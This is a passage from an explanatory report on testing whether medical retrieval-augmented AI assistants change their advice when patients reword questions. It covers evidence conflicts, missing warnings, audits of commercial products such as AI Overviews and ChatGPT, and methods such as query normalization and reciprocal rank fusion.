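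The absent pairs also matter. They make up 91.1% of all comparisons, partly because a handbook for patients awaiting surgery has little need to cover life after it. The study's generator flagged when a handbook had no answer, but an ordinary assistant may generate an answer anyway, from the other search results or from its training.

The handbooks did not answer 82% of the questions about reproductive health, and the judge rated 86% of the disagreements between answers on this topic highly significant. One recurring subject was how long before pregnancy to stop taking mycophenolate, an anti-rejection drug that can harm a fetus. By contrast, the judge rated only 15% to 25% of disagreements about lifting weights highly significant.

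### Better search can reveal more disagreement

The system used for these figures left fewer questions unanswered than an earlier version did. The average share of absent answers across the organ groups fell by 13.6 percentage points, to about 68%. The share of questions with at least one divergent pair rose by 15.9 points, even though the rate of divergence among comparable pairs fell by about three points.

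This is expected, because two handbooks can disagree only if the system finds an answer in both. If gaps in one handbook were unrelated to gaps in another, the drop in absent answers would raise the share of comparable pairs from about 3% to 10%. With about three times as many pairs to compare, more questions would have at least one disagreement.

The May paper attributes the change to better retrieval. The search design, HERO-QA, reads short handbooks whole and searches only the longer ones. Li, Padman and Krishnan are more cautious in July, because the new version also had a different generator and judge, and the comparison cannot separate their effects from that of retrieval. Still, a developer who improves a search should expect more disagreements between sources, which are not evidence that the new search is worse.

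### Relevant passages that disagree

Conflicting advice can also come from a single search. *A Hierarchical Consistency Framework for Auditing Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (September 2026) tested this with a small set of clean documents and altered copies containing plausible errors. One copy raised the top daily dose of atorvastatin, a cholesterol drug, from 80 mg to 160 mg. The researchers ran the same 25 questions on four versions of the corpus. The version that combined clean documents with factually altered copies had the highest average similarity between questions and passages (0.884). It also had the lowest score for agreement between answers and passages (0.878, compared with 0.984 for the clean corpus).

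Similarity did not reveal the errors because it mostly reflects the topic. In one case, the assistant correctly answered that statin treatment usually continues indefinitely, although another retrieved passage allowed patients to stop after one to three years. That answer would pass an accuracy test, but if a rewording dropped the correct passage and kept the other, the assistant could give the opposite advice.

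The corpora were tiny, the errors were invented, and the researchers work for the company whose product they used. The scores are also uncertain because each question was run only once and the judge was not validated. But a few clear cases are enough to show that relevance does not guarantee agreement.

Real medical sources disagree too, though how often is unclear. *Contradictions in Context* matched questions about 1,476 medicines with PubMed abstracts and used an automatic detector to score, from 0 to 1, how strongly each abstract contradicted the others found for the same question. Of the abstracts, 29% scored at least 0.8. This probably exaggerates the problem, because the detector scored two abstracts by their most contradictory pair of sentences, which may describe different patients or doses.

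Reference works for clinicians differ as well. *Screening for Potential Drug–Drug Interactions in Patients Receiving Anticoagulant Therapy* compared how three databases graded 107 interactions involving anticoagulants such as warfarin:

| | Micromedex | Lexicomp | Drugs.com |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graded "major" | 60.7% | 15.9% | 22.4% |
| Advice: avoid or substitute | 23.4% | 15.0% | 13.1% |
| Advice: monitor only | 37.4% | 69.2% | 66.4% |
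| Advice: no action | 0.9% | 12.1% | 3.7% |

The share graded "major" varied almost fourfold, but the share that came with advice to avoid the combination varied less than twofold. Two answers may therefore describe the same risk in different words and still recommend the same action, and a tester who compared only the wording would overstate the difference.

Whether a warning appears at all sometimes depends on the source. In *Herbal medicine use disclosure, database-flagged potential herb-drug interactions*, a study of patients in Vietnam, four databases together listed 120 interactions between herbs and drugs. Only two appeared in all four, and 104 appeared in just one.

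### When the order of passages changes the answer

Han, Lan and Kilicoglu (2026), in *When Evidence Conflicts*, measured what conflicting passages do to answers. They used 920 yes-or-no health questions, each paired with one web page that supports the correct answer and one that contradicts it. Six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters answered under five conditions:

| Evidence given to the model | Average accuracy |
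|---|---|
| None | 82.4% |
| Correct page only | 91.6% |
| Contradicting page only | 42.5% |
| Both, correct page first | 82.5% |
| Both, contradicting page first | 71.4% |

Replacing the correct page with the contradicting one cut accuracy by about 49 points. This is close to a worst case, because some of the pages contain outright misinformation, such as a claim that vaping is harmless. A corpus of clinical guidelines should contain much less of it.

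The last two rows matter even for a curated corpus. Reversing the order of the same two pages changed between 11.4% and 25.2% of answers, depending on the model. A rewording can reorder passages without replacing any, and retrieval overlap would still be 1 because it ignores order. A tester should therefore record each passage's rank as well as whether the search returned it.

The models' confidence was a poor guide to which answers needed checking. When they had only the contradicting page, their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

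### How evidence gets lost on the way to the answer

A generator can also ignore a good passage or misread an irrelevant one. Kim and colleagues followed the evidence through each stage. GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B each answered 200 questions with and without search. Half the questions came from patients and half were in the style of the US medical licensing exam. Eighteen medical experts made 80,502 judgements (80,482 in the revised version) about the 800 answers. For each question, the experts had a list of "must-have" statements, like the clinician's list of required content for the warfarin question.

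Few of the sixteen passages retrieved for each question were relevant, but together they supported 40.7% of the must-have statements in the revised analysis, up from 33% in the original. The passages the models cited supported fewer, 30.6% for GPT-4o and 22.1% for Llama. In the original analysis, GPT-4o cited about half of the relevant passages it received and Llama just over a quarter. So even when two wordings retrieve the same vital passage, the model may use it in one answer and not in the other.

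Search made the answers slightly worse on average. In the original analysis, the factual accuracy of GPT-4o's answers fell by up to 6%, and Llama's coverage of must-have statements fell by more than 5%. One GPT-4o answer gave 400 mg as the safest single dose of ibuprofen, citing a study of how the body processes the drug. That study used 400 mg but did not examine which dose was safest. If another wording of the question had retrieved a study that used 200 mg, the answer might have given 200 mg instead.

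Newer models do not avoid the problem entirely. In the revised version, GPT-5.4 scored 2.6 points lower with a conventional search than without one on five sets of medical questions, and 5.0 points lower on published clinical cases. Kim and colleagues suggest that strong models already contain most of the knowledge these tests cover, so irrelevant passages can only make their answers worse. Search may still help with recent guidelines and a hospital's own protocols.

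### Missing warnings

Answers labelled complementary can still differ in dangerous ways. Suppose two answers to the warfarin question both recommend paracetamol, but only one warns against ibuprofen. Nothing in them conflicts, so a judge could reasonably call them complementary. But a patient who gets the answer without the warning may take ibuprofen. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) points out that researchers have studied such omissions less than factual errors, safety or empathy.

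In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) found that most of the serious errors were omissions. They took 100 cases based on questions that doctors had sent to specialists, listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take, and had three physicians rate each action from 1 to 9. An answer was in error if it left out an action rated 7 or more, or recommended one rated 3 or less. The further the rating was from the middle of the scale, the more serious the potential harm.

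Depending on the system, between 2.9% and 24.6% of cases had an error that could cause severe harm, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. The automatic grader often counted an action as missing if an answer implied it without stating it. This strictness makes the omission rate harder to interpret for doctors, who can fill in an obvious step, but it is more appropriate for patients, who may not know that a step is missing.

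Wu and colleagues also tested ten variants of each case, with changes such as an extra item of medical history. Specialists had confirmed that the changes should not affect the recommendations, but every model still performed worse. This is some of the closest evidence that irrelevant details can make clinically graded advice worse, although adding history changes a question more than rewording it does.

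### A grading procedure

The tester should first check each answer separately against the clinician's list of required content, because two consistent answers can both omit a warning. This check is also more reliable than judging correctness in general. In the evaluation by Kim and colleagues, agreement between experts was 0.742 on whether an answer covered a must-have statement and 0.512 on whether a statement was factually correct, where 1 is perfect agreement.

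Next, the tester writes down what a patient would do after reading each answer: which drug they would take or avoid, at what dose, and whether and how soon they would seek help. Two answers differ if they lead to different actions, or if one omits a required warning, whatever label the judge gives them. Here are some invented pairs for a patient who takes warfarin:

| First answer | Second answer | Likely label | Grade |
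|---|---|---|---|
| Take paracetamol; avoid ibuprofen | The same, plus advice to rest | Complementary | Harmless |
| Take paracetamol; avoid ibuprofen | Take paracetamol | Complementary | Missing warning |
| Avoid ibuprofen unless a doctor agrees | Take the lowest dose of ibuprofen | Divergent | Different action |
| Black stools: go to hospital now | Black stools: see a doctor this week | Divergent | Different urgency |

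An LLM judge can sort the pairs first, but two clinicians should independently review every pair it labels divergent or contradictory and every pair in which only one answer contains a required item. They should also review a random sample of the remaining pairs to check the judge. If the judge flags 80 of 400 pairs, a random tenth of the other 320 brings the total to a manageable 112.

For each real difference, the clinicians rate the harm that could follow if the patient acted on the worse answer. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used a suitable five-level scale from the World Health Organization: none, mild, moderate, severe and death. Severe harm includes outcomes that need life-saving treatment or cause major lasting damage.

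Clinicians will sometimes disagree about how severe an error is. Wu and colleagues counted an error as severe only if all three physicians rated it so, and otherwise lowered it by one level. That rule suits a benchmark, where a few stray ratings could distort the comparison between models. A developer deciding whether to release an assistant should instead use the more serious rating until the clinicians have discussed the case, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed bleed.

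The acceptable rate of differences should depend on the subject. A developer might tolerate different advice about exercise for 5% of questions, but should investigate every difference in a dose, a drug interaction or the urgency of seeking care. A program can flag every pair of answers in which the drug names, numbers or time limits differ, even if the judge labels them consistent.

The tester should also report these categories separately, because a test with a good overall result may include very few of the dangerous questions. For example, a test of 300 questions might show no serious differences, but if only 20 of the questions concern drug interactions, the rate of serious differences for such questions could still be as high as 14%.

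## Testing a product whose search cannot be inspected

A hospital considering a commercial assistant, or a researcher checking one that patients already use, usually sees only its answers and citations. The company controls the retriever, the corpus and the model, and can change any of them without notice. An outsider therefore can't compare the retrieved passages or give two wordings the same evidence. They can still test whether rewording a question changes the advice more than repeating the same wording does.

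### Repeats first, then rewordings

Each run should start in a new conversation, because otherwise the assistant also receives the earlier wording and its own earlier answer. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) connected no medical records and used ChatGPT's temporary chats, which stay out of the product's long-term memory. Where temporary chats weren't available, they deleted each conversation after copying the answer.

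The tester first asks the original question several times, then asks each rewording the same number of times. The number of runs needed depends on the purpose. If an assistant leaves out a warning in one answer in five, there is a 51% chance that three runs will all include it and a 17% chance that eight will. *Don't Measure Once* (Schulte, Bleeker and Kaufmann, 2026) recommends at least eight runs per question for estimating how often a source appears, based on Swiss consumer questions about topics such as running shoes and phone contracts. Three runs each may be enough for an average over many medical questions because, as with rewordings, adding questions usually helps more than adding runs, but a single question about a dangerous interaction should be run more times.

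The tester should mix repeats and rewordings over the same few days. If the repeats ran in March and the rewordings in May, changes over time could easily look like an effect of wording. In *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026) ran the same general queries twice at the same time and found a page overlap of 0.66 for Google's AI Overviews, the generated answers that appear above ordinary search results. The survey *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines* (2026) reports another audit in which the overlap over two months was only 0.18. The gap is large, although the two audits used different queries.

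For every run, the tester should save the date, the model, the full answer, all the cited pages and the settings, including the device, the account and whether web search was on. In the test by Grossman and colleagues, changing the city hardly affected the sources of AI Overviews, but switching between a phone and a desktop computer lowered the page overlap from 0.66 to 0.55. The list of cited pages also depends on where the tester looks. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of product recommendations, AI Overviews cited an average of 5.8 pages within the text and 7.2 in the separate source panel. The tester can use either list but should use the same one for every run.

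Some answers have no citations. Schulte and colleagues excluded these answers when they compared sources within a day, which removed 57.8% of ChatGPT's runs. Excluding them makes sense for measuring how stable the sources are, but in a medical test it could hide an important failure, where a rewording stops the assistant from searching. The tester should therefore report separately how often each wording produced an answer without citations.

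### Two invented products

Suppose a tester asks each of two products both "Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" and "Is Advil OK with my blood thinner?", five times per question, and checks every answer for the warning against ibuprofen. The results are invented.

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with the warning, "warfarin" wording | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Answers with the warning, "blood thinner" wording | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
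| Agreement between repeats of one wording | 50% | 80% |
| Agreement between the two wordings | 56% | 20% |
| Cited-page overlap between repeats | 0.18 | 0.60 |
| Cited-page overlap between wordings | 0.17 | 0.25 |

Two answers agree if both include the warning or both omit it. The five answers to each wording form ten pairs. For product A, six pairs agree for the first wording and four for the second, an average of 50%. Pairing each answer to the first wording with each answer to the second gives 25 pairs, of which 4 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 14 agree, or 56%. Answers to different wordings agree no less often than answers to the same one, so there is no sign that rewording matters. Comparing the cited pages leads to the same conclusion. A tester who asked each wording once would have had a 44% chance of getting different advice, and would probably have blamed the wording.

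Product A is still unsafe because it omits the warning in three of ten answers. The developer needs to fix its general unreliability, and making the search less sensitive to wording would not be enough.

For product B, agreement falls from 80% between repeats to 20% between wordings, so rewording adds 60 percentage points of disagreement. One question is not enough to establish this, because if wording made no difference and the six warnings fell at random among the ten answers, a five-to-one split between the wordings would still occur about 5% of the time. The tester should calculate the difference for each of many questions and average the results.

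Grossman and colleagues found real examples of both patterns, though not with medical questions. They made small edits to 200 queries, such as changing "what is" to "what's" or adding a question mark, and compared the ranked sources using rank-biased overlap. This score also runs from 0 to 1 but gives more weight to the top of the list.

| Product | Same query repeated | Query slightly edited |
|---|---|---|
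| Ordinary Google search | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| AI Overviews | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.52 | 0.50 |

Editing a query changed the sources of AI Overviews and Gemini by almost the same amount, but Gemini's sources changed nearly as much when the same query was repeated without edits. Without the repeats, the two products would have seemed equally sensitive to wording. The repeats came from a separate sample of 100 queries, so some of the difference between repeats and edits could be due to the questions. A medical tester should repeat and edit the same questions.

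Answers whose sources differed more also tended to differ more in wording. For AI Overviews, the correlation between source similarity and wording similarity was 0.62, but this doesn't show that the advice changed.

### Fifty patient questions, asked again and again

The study by Pu and colleagues gives the best medical figures on how much a commercial product varies when asked the same question again. In April 2026 they took 50 questions that patients had sent to an online consultation service and asked GPT-5.4 each one three times by two routes, the ChatGPT website and the programming interface (API), which most researchers use because they can automate it. Web search was on for both. The table shows the overlap between answers to the same question.

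| What the answers shared | Repeats by one route | Across the two routes |
|---|---|---|
| Cited pages | 17% to 18% | 10.9% |
| Cited websites | 39% | 29.8% |
| Clinical concepts | 62% | 59% |
| Levels of care | 74% | 71% |

Each answer cited between four and five pages, so an overlap of 17% to 18% means two answers to an identical question typically shared only about one page. They shared nearly two of roughly three websites, which suggests that ChatGPT often went back to the same website but cited a different page. If a tester reworded these questions and found a page overlap of 17%, that result would not be evidence that the rewording had changed anything.

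The clinical concepts were the conditions, tests, treatments and referrals that an answer mentioned and the patient had not. These overlapped far more than the pages did, so much of the change in sources probably made little difference to the content. But with an overlap of 62%, nearly two in five of the distinct concepts appeared in only one of the two answers, and the figure does not show whether the missing ones mattered to the patient.

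The 74% overlap for levels of care is little better than chance. There were only five levels, from self-care to calling an ambulance, and the average answer named about four of them. Two answers that each named four levels at random would overlap by 68% on average. A more useful test would record which level each answer recommended for the patient's current symptoms.

The changing sources may not explain the changing concepts. Pu and colleagues also asked GPT-5.3 the same questions through the API with no search tool, and the concepts in its repeated answers overlapped by 66%, so answers can vary about as much without any web pages. However, this comparison does not rule out an effect of search, because GPT-5.4, which did search, also used extended reasoning. That could have made its answers steadier and offset any effect of the changing pages. A tester could get a clearer result by running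 one model with search on and off, if the product allows it.

Testing a product through its API may not show the sources that website users get. Pu and colleagues matched the model and settings as closely as they could, but the sources still differed more between the API and the website than between repeats. The company can add instructions to the website version that outsiders cannot see or copy. For clinical concepts, the extra difference was only about three points, so an API test may still give a fair idea of the advice, but it should not replace a test of the version that patients use.

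The wording of a question may determine which mode of a product answers it. Pu and colleagues also tried ChatGPT Health, a mode for personal health questions. They selected it by hand for all 50 questions, but it activated for only 42. The other eight all concerned someone else's health. A tester who changed "I take warfarin" to "my mother takes warfarin" might therefore be comparing two modes without knowing it.

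Pu and colleagues did not test rewordings, and newer models have replaced the two they used. But a tester can apply their method directly to rewordings, comparing answers across wordings with repeats of each wording, as they did for routes.

### What citations leave out

The pages an answer cites are only some of the pages that the search retrieved. Kim and colleagues found that models leave many relevant passages uncited, so two answers can have different citations even if their searches returned identical results. Two answers can also cite the same long page but draw on different passages from it.

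Citations can also be a poor record of where statements came from. In September 2026, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues sent 3,611 health questions to Google and checked the AI Overviews against the pages they cited (*Does the Citation Matter?*, 2026). After correcting for errors by their automatic checker, they estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7% of the statements with citations. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. About 9% of the overviews cited nothing, and this was more common for questions the researchers classed as high-risk (17.6%) than for low-risk ones (6.4%).

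Agnoli and colleagues also found no relationship between how well the cited pages supported an overview and how accurate the overview was, as judged against criteria written by physicians. An outsider testing the product should therefore treat the advice as the main result and changes in the citations as a clue to why the advice changed.

### High repeatability with a single wording

Many medical evaluations test each question only once. In *Applications of large language models in tumor boards*, Konzmann, Henkel and colleagues (2026) reviewed 31 studies of how language models perform at the work of hospital cancer teams, and only nine had repeated identical queries. In one breast cancer study, 32% of ChatGPT's responses were fully consistent, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet was consistent every time in a study of head and neck cancer. The cases and scoring differed, so these figures don't show which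 model is more consistent. They are even harder to interpret because only three of the 31 studies fully reported settings such as temperature.

UroBot, an assistant that searches the European urology guidelines, has one of the highest repeatability scores. *Superhuman performance on urology board questions using an explainable language model* (Hetz, Carl and colleagues, 2024) tested it on 200 multiple-choice questions, ten times each. The version built on GPT-4o had a Fleiss' kappa (a measure of agreement that allows for more than two sets of answers) of 0.979 across the ten runs. GPT-4o without the guidelines scored 0.943.

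Search probably made the answers more stable in this test. The text of each question never changed, so every repeat should have retrieved the same ten passages from an unchanged index. The generator then worked from the same evidence each time, at a temperature of 0.1, and only had to choose an option. The test therefore could not show how rewording a question changes the evidence retrieved. Hetz and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study the effect of different prompts.

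An assistant can give the same advice every time a question is repeated, yet change that advice when the question is reworded. For example, it might include the bleeding warning in all ten answers about "warfarin" and in none of ten about a "blood thinner". High repeatability does make the effect of rewording easier to test, because any change in the advice is then unlikely to be random.

Hetz and colleagues also tested an older assistant, Uro_Chat, by typing the questions into its website. Like UroBot, it searched urology guidelines, but its kappa was 0.704, compared with 0.920 for a version of UroBot built on GPT-3.5, the same family of models as Uro_Chat. Something other than the basic design must have made Uro_Chat less stable, but an outsider with access only to the website cannot tell what.

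When a question is repeated months later, it can be hard to tell whether a changed answer comes from a new model or from ordinary variation between runs. In *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules*, Effraimidis, Kasotas and colleagues (2026) gave three chatbots the same 12 cases twice, 11 months apart, using the same prompt and account. ChatGPT changed its answer in four cases, Copilot in five and Gemini in seven. Some changes brought the answers closer to the guidelines and others took them further away. Gemini had moved from version 1.0 Pro to 2.5 Pro between the two dates, which could explain its changes, but so could ordinary variation, because the researchers collected only one answer per case on each date. A few repeats on both dates would have helped to separate the two explanations.

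The choice of score also matters. In *ChatGPT Responses in Hard Flaccid Syndrome*, 14 of 16 answers received the same accuracy rating in two sessions four days apart, but identical ratings don't show that the two sessions gave the same advice.

### Leading questions

*Retrieval-augmented systems can be dangerous medical communicators* (Wong, Ali and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest evidence that wording affects the medical answers of commercial search products. The researchers sent 178 health queries to AI Overviews and Perplexity, an AI search engine, and used GPT-4o to label the answers, with spot checks.

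Some queries were about 13 disputed conditions, such as adrenal fatigue and chronic Lyme disease. When the query was just the condition's name, every answer from both products mentioned that the diagnosis was disputed. When the query was for the condition's symptoms, only 56% of Google's answers and 69% of Perplexity's did so. The two kinds of query seek different information, so they are not strictly rewordings, but a patient needs to know about the dispute in either case. Variation between repeated runs is unlikely to explain drops this large, since every answer to a name-only query included the caveat. With only 13 conditions, the exact percentages are uncertain.

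Better retrieval might not have fixed this. Wong and colleagues observed that some answers listed symptoms without mentioning the controversy, even though the cited sources discussed it. The assistant had answered the question literally and left out information that would have challenged the patient's assumption.

Wong and colleagues also asked AI Overviews and Perplexity why each of 28 medical procedures was safe and why it was dangerous. The pages cited for the two questions overlapped by an average of 0.16 for AI Overviews and 0.31 for Perplexity. Wong and colleagues take this as evidence that the products select sources to suit the slant of the question, but they did not report how much the pages overlapped when the same question was repeated. Their interpretation is plausible for AI Overviews, because Grossman and colleagues later found an overlap of 0.66 between repeats. It is much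 less certain for Perplexity. When Schulte and colleagues repeated the same consumer questions within a day, Perplexity's sources overlapped by only 0.28, no more than they did for the opposite questions. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) puts the figure for repeats nearer 0.50, counting websites instead of pages. The framing may therefore have had a large effect on Perplexity's sources or almost none.

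The content of the answers is stronger evidence than the overlap in cited pages, because two answers can cite the same page but use opposite parts of it. An answer to the "dangerous" question cited a British page on the early risks of kidney transplants and warned of blood clots and of nerve damage in up to 5% of patients. The answer to the "safe" question cited the same page to say that the risk of getting cancer from a donated kidney is very low. A tester who compared only the page addresses would have counted this as perfect agreement. The example also fits Yun and colleagues' finding that opposite framings can change a model's conclusions even when the evidence stays the same.

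Wong and colleagues asked about the complications of each procedure in up to three wordings, such as "Complications of breast biopsies" and "What are complications of breast biopsies". Only 4% of Google's answers and 5% of Perplexity's gave any figures on how often complications occur. Because both products nearly always omitted these figures, comparing their answers across wordings would rarely reveal the omission. The clinician's list of required content is therefore needed here too.

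Both products have changed a great deal since early 2025, so the percentages may no longer apply. The same queries would test a current assistant well, provided the tester also repeats each one.

### Tools for clinicians

OpenEvidence, an assistant that many US doctors use, searches medical literature and cites it in its answers. In their product review *OpenEvidence*, Martyniuk and McNeil (2026) warn that the same question can produce different results on different days, computers or accounts. They asked about cervical screening on 15 April 2026 and again on 13 May, using the mode that writes long reports. The first report had 13 references and the second had 23. Even if the second kept all 13, the overlap would be only 0.57 (13 of 23). A single pair of reports a month apart can't show whether changes in the literature, changes in the product or chance caused the difference.

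Larger studies of OpenEvidence have measured other qualities. Lotan, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties*, checked all 4,979 citations in its answers to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated, but did not assess whether the references supported the answers. Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, had 149 physicians compare answers from different AI tools without knowing which tool wrote each one. The questions included 620 that doctors had asked OpenEvidence in practice, so the wording was realistic. These comparisons show which answer physicians prefer for a given question, but a tool could win most of them and still give different advice to a doctor who worded the question differently.

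A clinician with an account could run the missing test by asking 50 questions in two wordings, three times each, for a total of 300 queries. They would need to finish quickly and record the model used for each query, because Healthtech Analytics reports that OpenEvidence has released four new models and that one is due to become the default.

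## Making the search less dependent on wording

Developers can make retrieved passages less dependent on wording in two main ways. They can turn differently worded questions into one standard form before the search, which is called query normalization, or they can search with several wordings and pool the results. However, normalization can change what the patient asked, and pooling can drop a warning that appeared in the results for one wording.

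### Turning a question into a standard form

Normalization usually relies on a medical vocabulary. The US National Library of Medicine publishes the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which links the different names for a medical concept, including the brand and generic names of drugs. It also publishes Medical Subject Headings (MeSH), the standard terms it uses to index articles in PubMed. *ClinFusion* (2026) describes a medical assistant that uses UMLS to map synonyms, abbreviations, brand names and variant spellings to standard concepts before it searches.

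Here are the steps for an invented question:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Patient's question | "is advill ok with my blood thiner? ive had no bleeds" |
| Correct the spelling | "Is Advil OK with my blood thinner? I've had no bleeds." |
| Map names to standard terms | Advil becomes ibuprofen; blood thinner becomes anticoagulant |
| Record details about the patient | No previous bleeding |
| Write the standard form | "Can a patient who takes an anticoagulant and has no history of bleeding take ibuprofen?" |

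The standard form uses words that a guideline is likely to use, so even BM25 can match them. If two patients' wordings produce exactly the same standard form, the searches are identical and should return the same passages. Even a small difference between the forms can change the results, because it can reorder passages with nearly equal scores.

"Can I take ibuprofen with warfarin?" would not lead to the same text as the question about a "blood thinner", because warfarin is only one of several anticoagulants. Replacing "blood thinner" with "warfarin" would be a guess, since the patient might take apixaban, which is also an anticoagulant, or might mean aspirin. Adding "anticoagulant" to the warfarin question is safer, and both searches would then include that term. ClinFusion also broadens its searches, using databases of linked medical concepts. One of them records contraindications, which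 can lead the search to relevant concepts that the question didn't mention.

Normalization can also make an evaluation less sensitive to wording without changing the search. *RAG-X* (2026) expands abbreviations such as "AAA" to "abdominal aortic aneurysm" in the retrieved passages, the answers and the reference answers. This makes the scoring fairer, but a patient who types "AAA" still gets the same passages.

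### When the rewriter changes the question

A vocabulary lookup gives the same result every time, but it cannot interpret a whole sentence. Developers can use a language model to write the standard form instead, and the model may leave out something important. These examples are invented:

| Patient's question | Faulty standard form | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| "I haven't stopped my warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen?" | "Can a patient who has stopped warfarin take ibuprofen?" | The search may miss the interaction warning |
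| "Can I take 1,000 mg of ibuprofen at once?" | "How should a patient take ibuprofen?" | The search may return general advice that doesn't address the dose |
| "I'm 30 weeks pregnant. Is Advil safe for a headache?" | "Is ibuprofen safe for a headache?" | The search may miss the pregnancy warning |

A test of consistency alone would not reveal these errors. If the rewriter drops the mention of pregnancy from every wording, all the searches may return the same passages, raising retrieval overlap to 1 even though every patient misses the warning. The tester therefore also needs questions that look alike but should be rewritten into different standard forms.

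The rewriter's instructions can make such errors more likely. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) includes a fallback prompt for matching a patient's symptom to a UMLS concept. Under this prompt, the model must return only a concept name of under six words and, if nothing matches exactly, choose the closest medical equivalent. It could shorten "chest pain only when I lie flat" to "chest pain", and it has no option to report that nothing fits. A developer who adapts this prompt for drug names should add that option.

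The same work tests a comparison method in which one call to the language model rephrases and expands the question, and a second call answers from both versions. Keeping the original question is a useful safeguard in an assistant that searches, because the generator can still take account of a pregnancy that the rewriter left out, although it may have no passage about pregnancy to cite. A program can also check that every number, drug name, negation and mention of pregnancy from the original question appears in the rewrite. If one is missing, the system can search with the original question too.

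Equivalent questions may also get different rewrites. If 80% of the rewordings of a question lead to one standard form and each of the others gets a form of its own, only about 64% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8) produce identical searches. Setting the rewriter's temperature to zero makes its output more consistent when the same wording is repeated, but does not make different wordings lead to the same text. A fixed template, such as drug names in alphabetical order followed by the patient's details, leaves less room for variation than a free sentence.

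### Matching questions to prepared ones

In *The Geometry of Queries*, Yang, Amar and colleagues (2024) at Verily, a health technology company, tried a different kind of standard form. They matched each patient's question to questions prepared from a corpus of 630 short articles for people with diabetes or high blood pressure. A language model wrote more than 8,000 questions about the articles, and a second prompt removed those that the articles did not answer, leaving about 4,800, or roughly eight per article. When a patient asks something, the system finds the closest prepared question and retrieves the article it came from.

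The researchers tested this on rephrased versions of the prepared questions and on new questions about the same articles. The table shows how often the top-ranked article was the one the model had used to write the test question.

| Search method | Rephrased questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary embedding search | 44% | 50% |
| Eight prepared questions per article | 89% | 53% |
| Two prepared questions per article | 59% | 42% |

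The method doubled the success rate for rephrased questions but added only three points for new ones. With two prepared questions per article, it did worse on new questions than an ordinary search. Its success therefore depends heavily on how well the prepared questions cover what patients ask. A developer could improve coverage by adding questions from the assistant's logs. The language and embedding models in the test are now old, and newer embeddings might reduce the method's advantage.

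Some of the rephrased questions may also have changed in meaning. The system ranked the source article first for 89% of them, but a language model used as a judge rated only 68% of the first-ranked articles as answering the question. So for at least 21% of the rephrased questions, the system ranked the source article first and the judge rejected it. The same judge had accepted the original questions, so either the rephrasing changed the meaning or the judge was inconsistent.

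Matching questions to questions also increases the danger from questions that look alike but have different answers. Yang, Amar and colleagues give the example of "Where was Queen Elizabeth born?" and "Where was the Queen of Spain born?", whose embeddings are closer to each other than to those of the texts that answer them. They use this to argue for comparing questions with questions, but it also shows that questions with different answers can have very similar embeddings. The embedding of "Can I take paracetamol with warfarin?" may well be close to that of the same question about ibuprofen, so the system should reject a match if the drug names differ.

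### Sorting questions by type

An assistant can also standardise how it handles each type of question. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Question Answering on a Heart Failure Dataset* (Zhang, Phan and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that sorts questions before searching. It quotes an educational website for factual questions, and adds advice to consult a professional for questions about lifestyle or managing the condition. It gives a fixed refusal to questions that are high-risk or outside the website's scope.

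Sorting is another step where wording could change the answer. GPT-3.5 correctly classified all 26 questions that called for a refusal, but only 43 of the 66 factual questions and 11 of the 17 about lifestyle and management. It would have refused 12 questions that the website could answer, including whether to take ACE inhibitors or ARBs, which are common heart drugs, with food. If another wording of the same question passed the classifier, one patient would get an answer and another a refusal. Zhang and colleagues did not test whether rewording changed the classification. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes.

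They also compared retrieval settings. For the factual questions, recall was:

| Model | Top 3 documents | Top 5 | Top 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 55% | 63% | 69% |
| BioBERT | 9% | 23% | 37% |
| TAS-B | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| MedCPT cross-encoder | 80% | 89% | 94% |

BioBERT, a model trained on medical text, did far worse than TAS-B, a general-purpose search model. Knowing medical language therefore seems to help little with search unless the model has also learned to match questions with documents. MedCPT was trained to do this on 255 million pairs of searches and articles from PubMed's logs.

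These scores may overstate how well the system would work for real patients, because GPT-3.5 wrote the questions from the same web pages that the system searched. The researchers acknowledge that the prototype has difficulty with lay terms and abbreviations such as "HF" for heart failure. They recommend adding a medical vocabulary and testing the system's robustness.

### Pooling several searches

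Instead of choosing one standard form, a system can search with several wordings. *IteraSim RAG* (2026), which describes an assistant for engineering simulations, combines searches for the user's question and three rewordings. To select five passages, it takes the top ten from each search and merges the lists with reciprocal rank fusion:

score(d) = Σ 1 / (60 + rankᵢ(d))

Here rankᵢ(d) is the position of passage d in list i, and the sum covers every list that includes the passage. The constant 60 is conventional. It narrows the gap between high and low positions, so tenth place counts only 13% less than first.

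A passage ranked third in one list and fourth in another scores 1/63 + 1/64 = 0.0315, while a passage ranked first in a single list scores 1/61 = 0.0164. Appearing in both lists therefore matters much more than ranking highly in one. Even a passage ranked 61st in both would narrowly beat one that came first in a single list.

The interaction warning in the earlier warfarin example ranked third for one wording and fourth for the other. Whether it survives pooling depends on how many passages the system takes from each search:

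| Passage | Ranks | Score, top 4 from each search | Score, top 5 from each search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warfarin and blood tests | 1 and 5 | 0.01639 | 0.03178 |
| Ibuprofen doses | 2 and 3 | 0.03200 | 0.03200 |
| Interaction warning | 3 and 4 | 0.03150 | 0.03150 |
| Advil | 4 and 1 | 0.03202 | 0.03202 |
| Living with a blood thinner | 5 and 2 | 0.01613 | 0.03151 |

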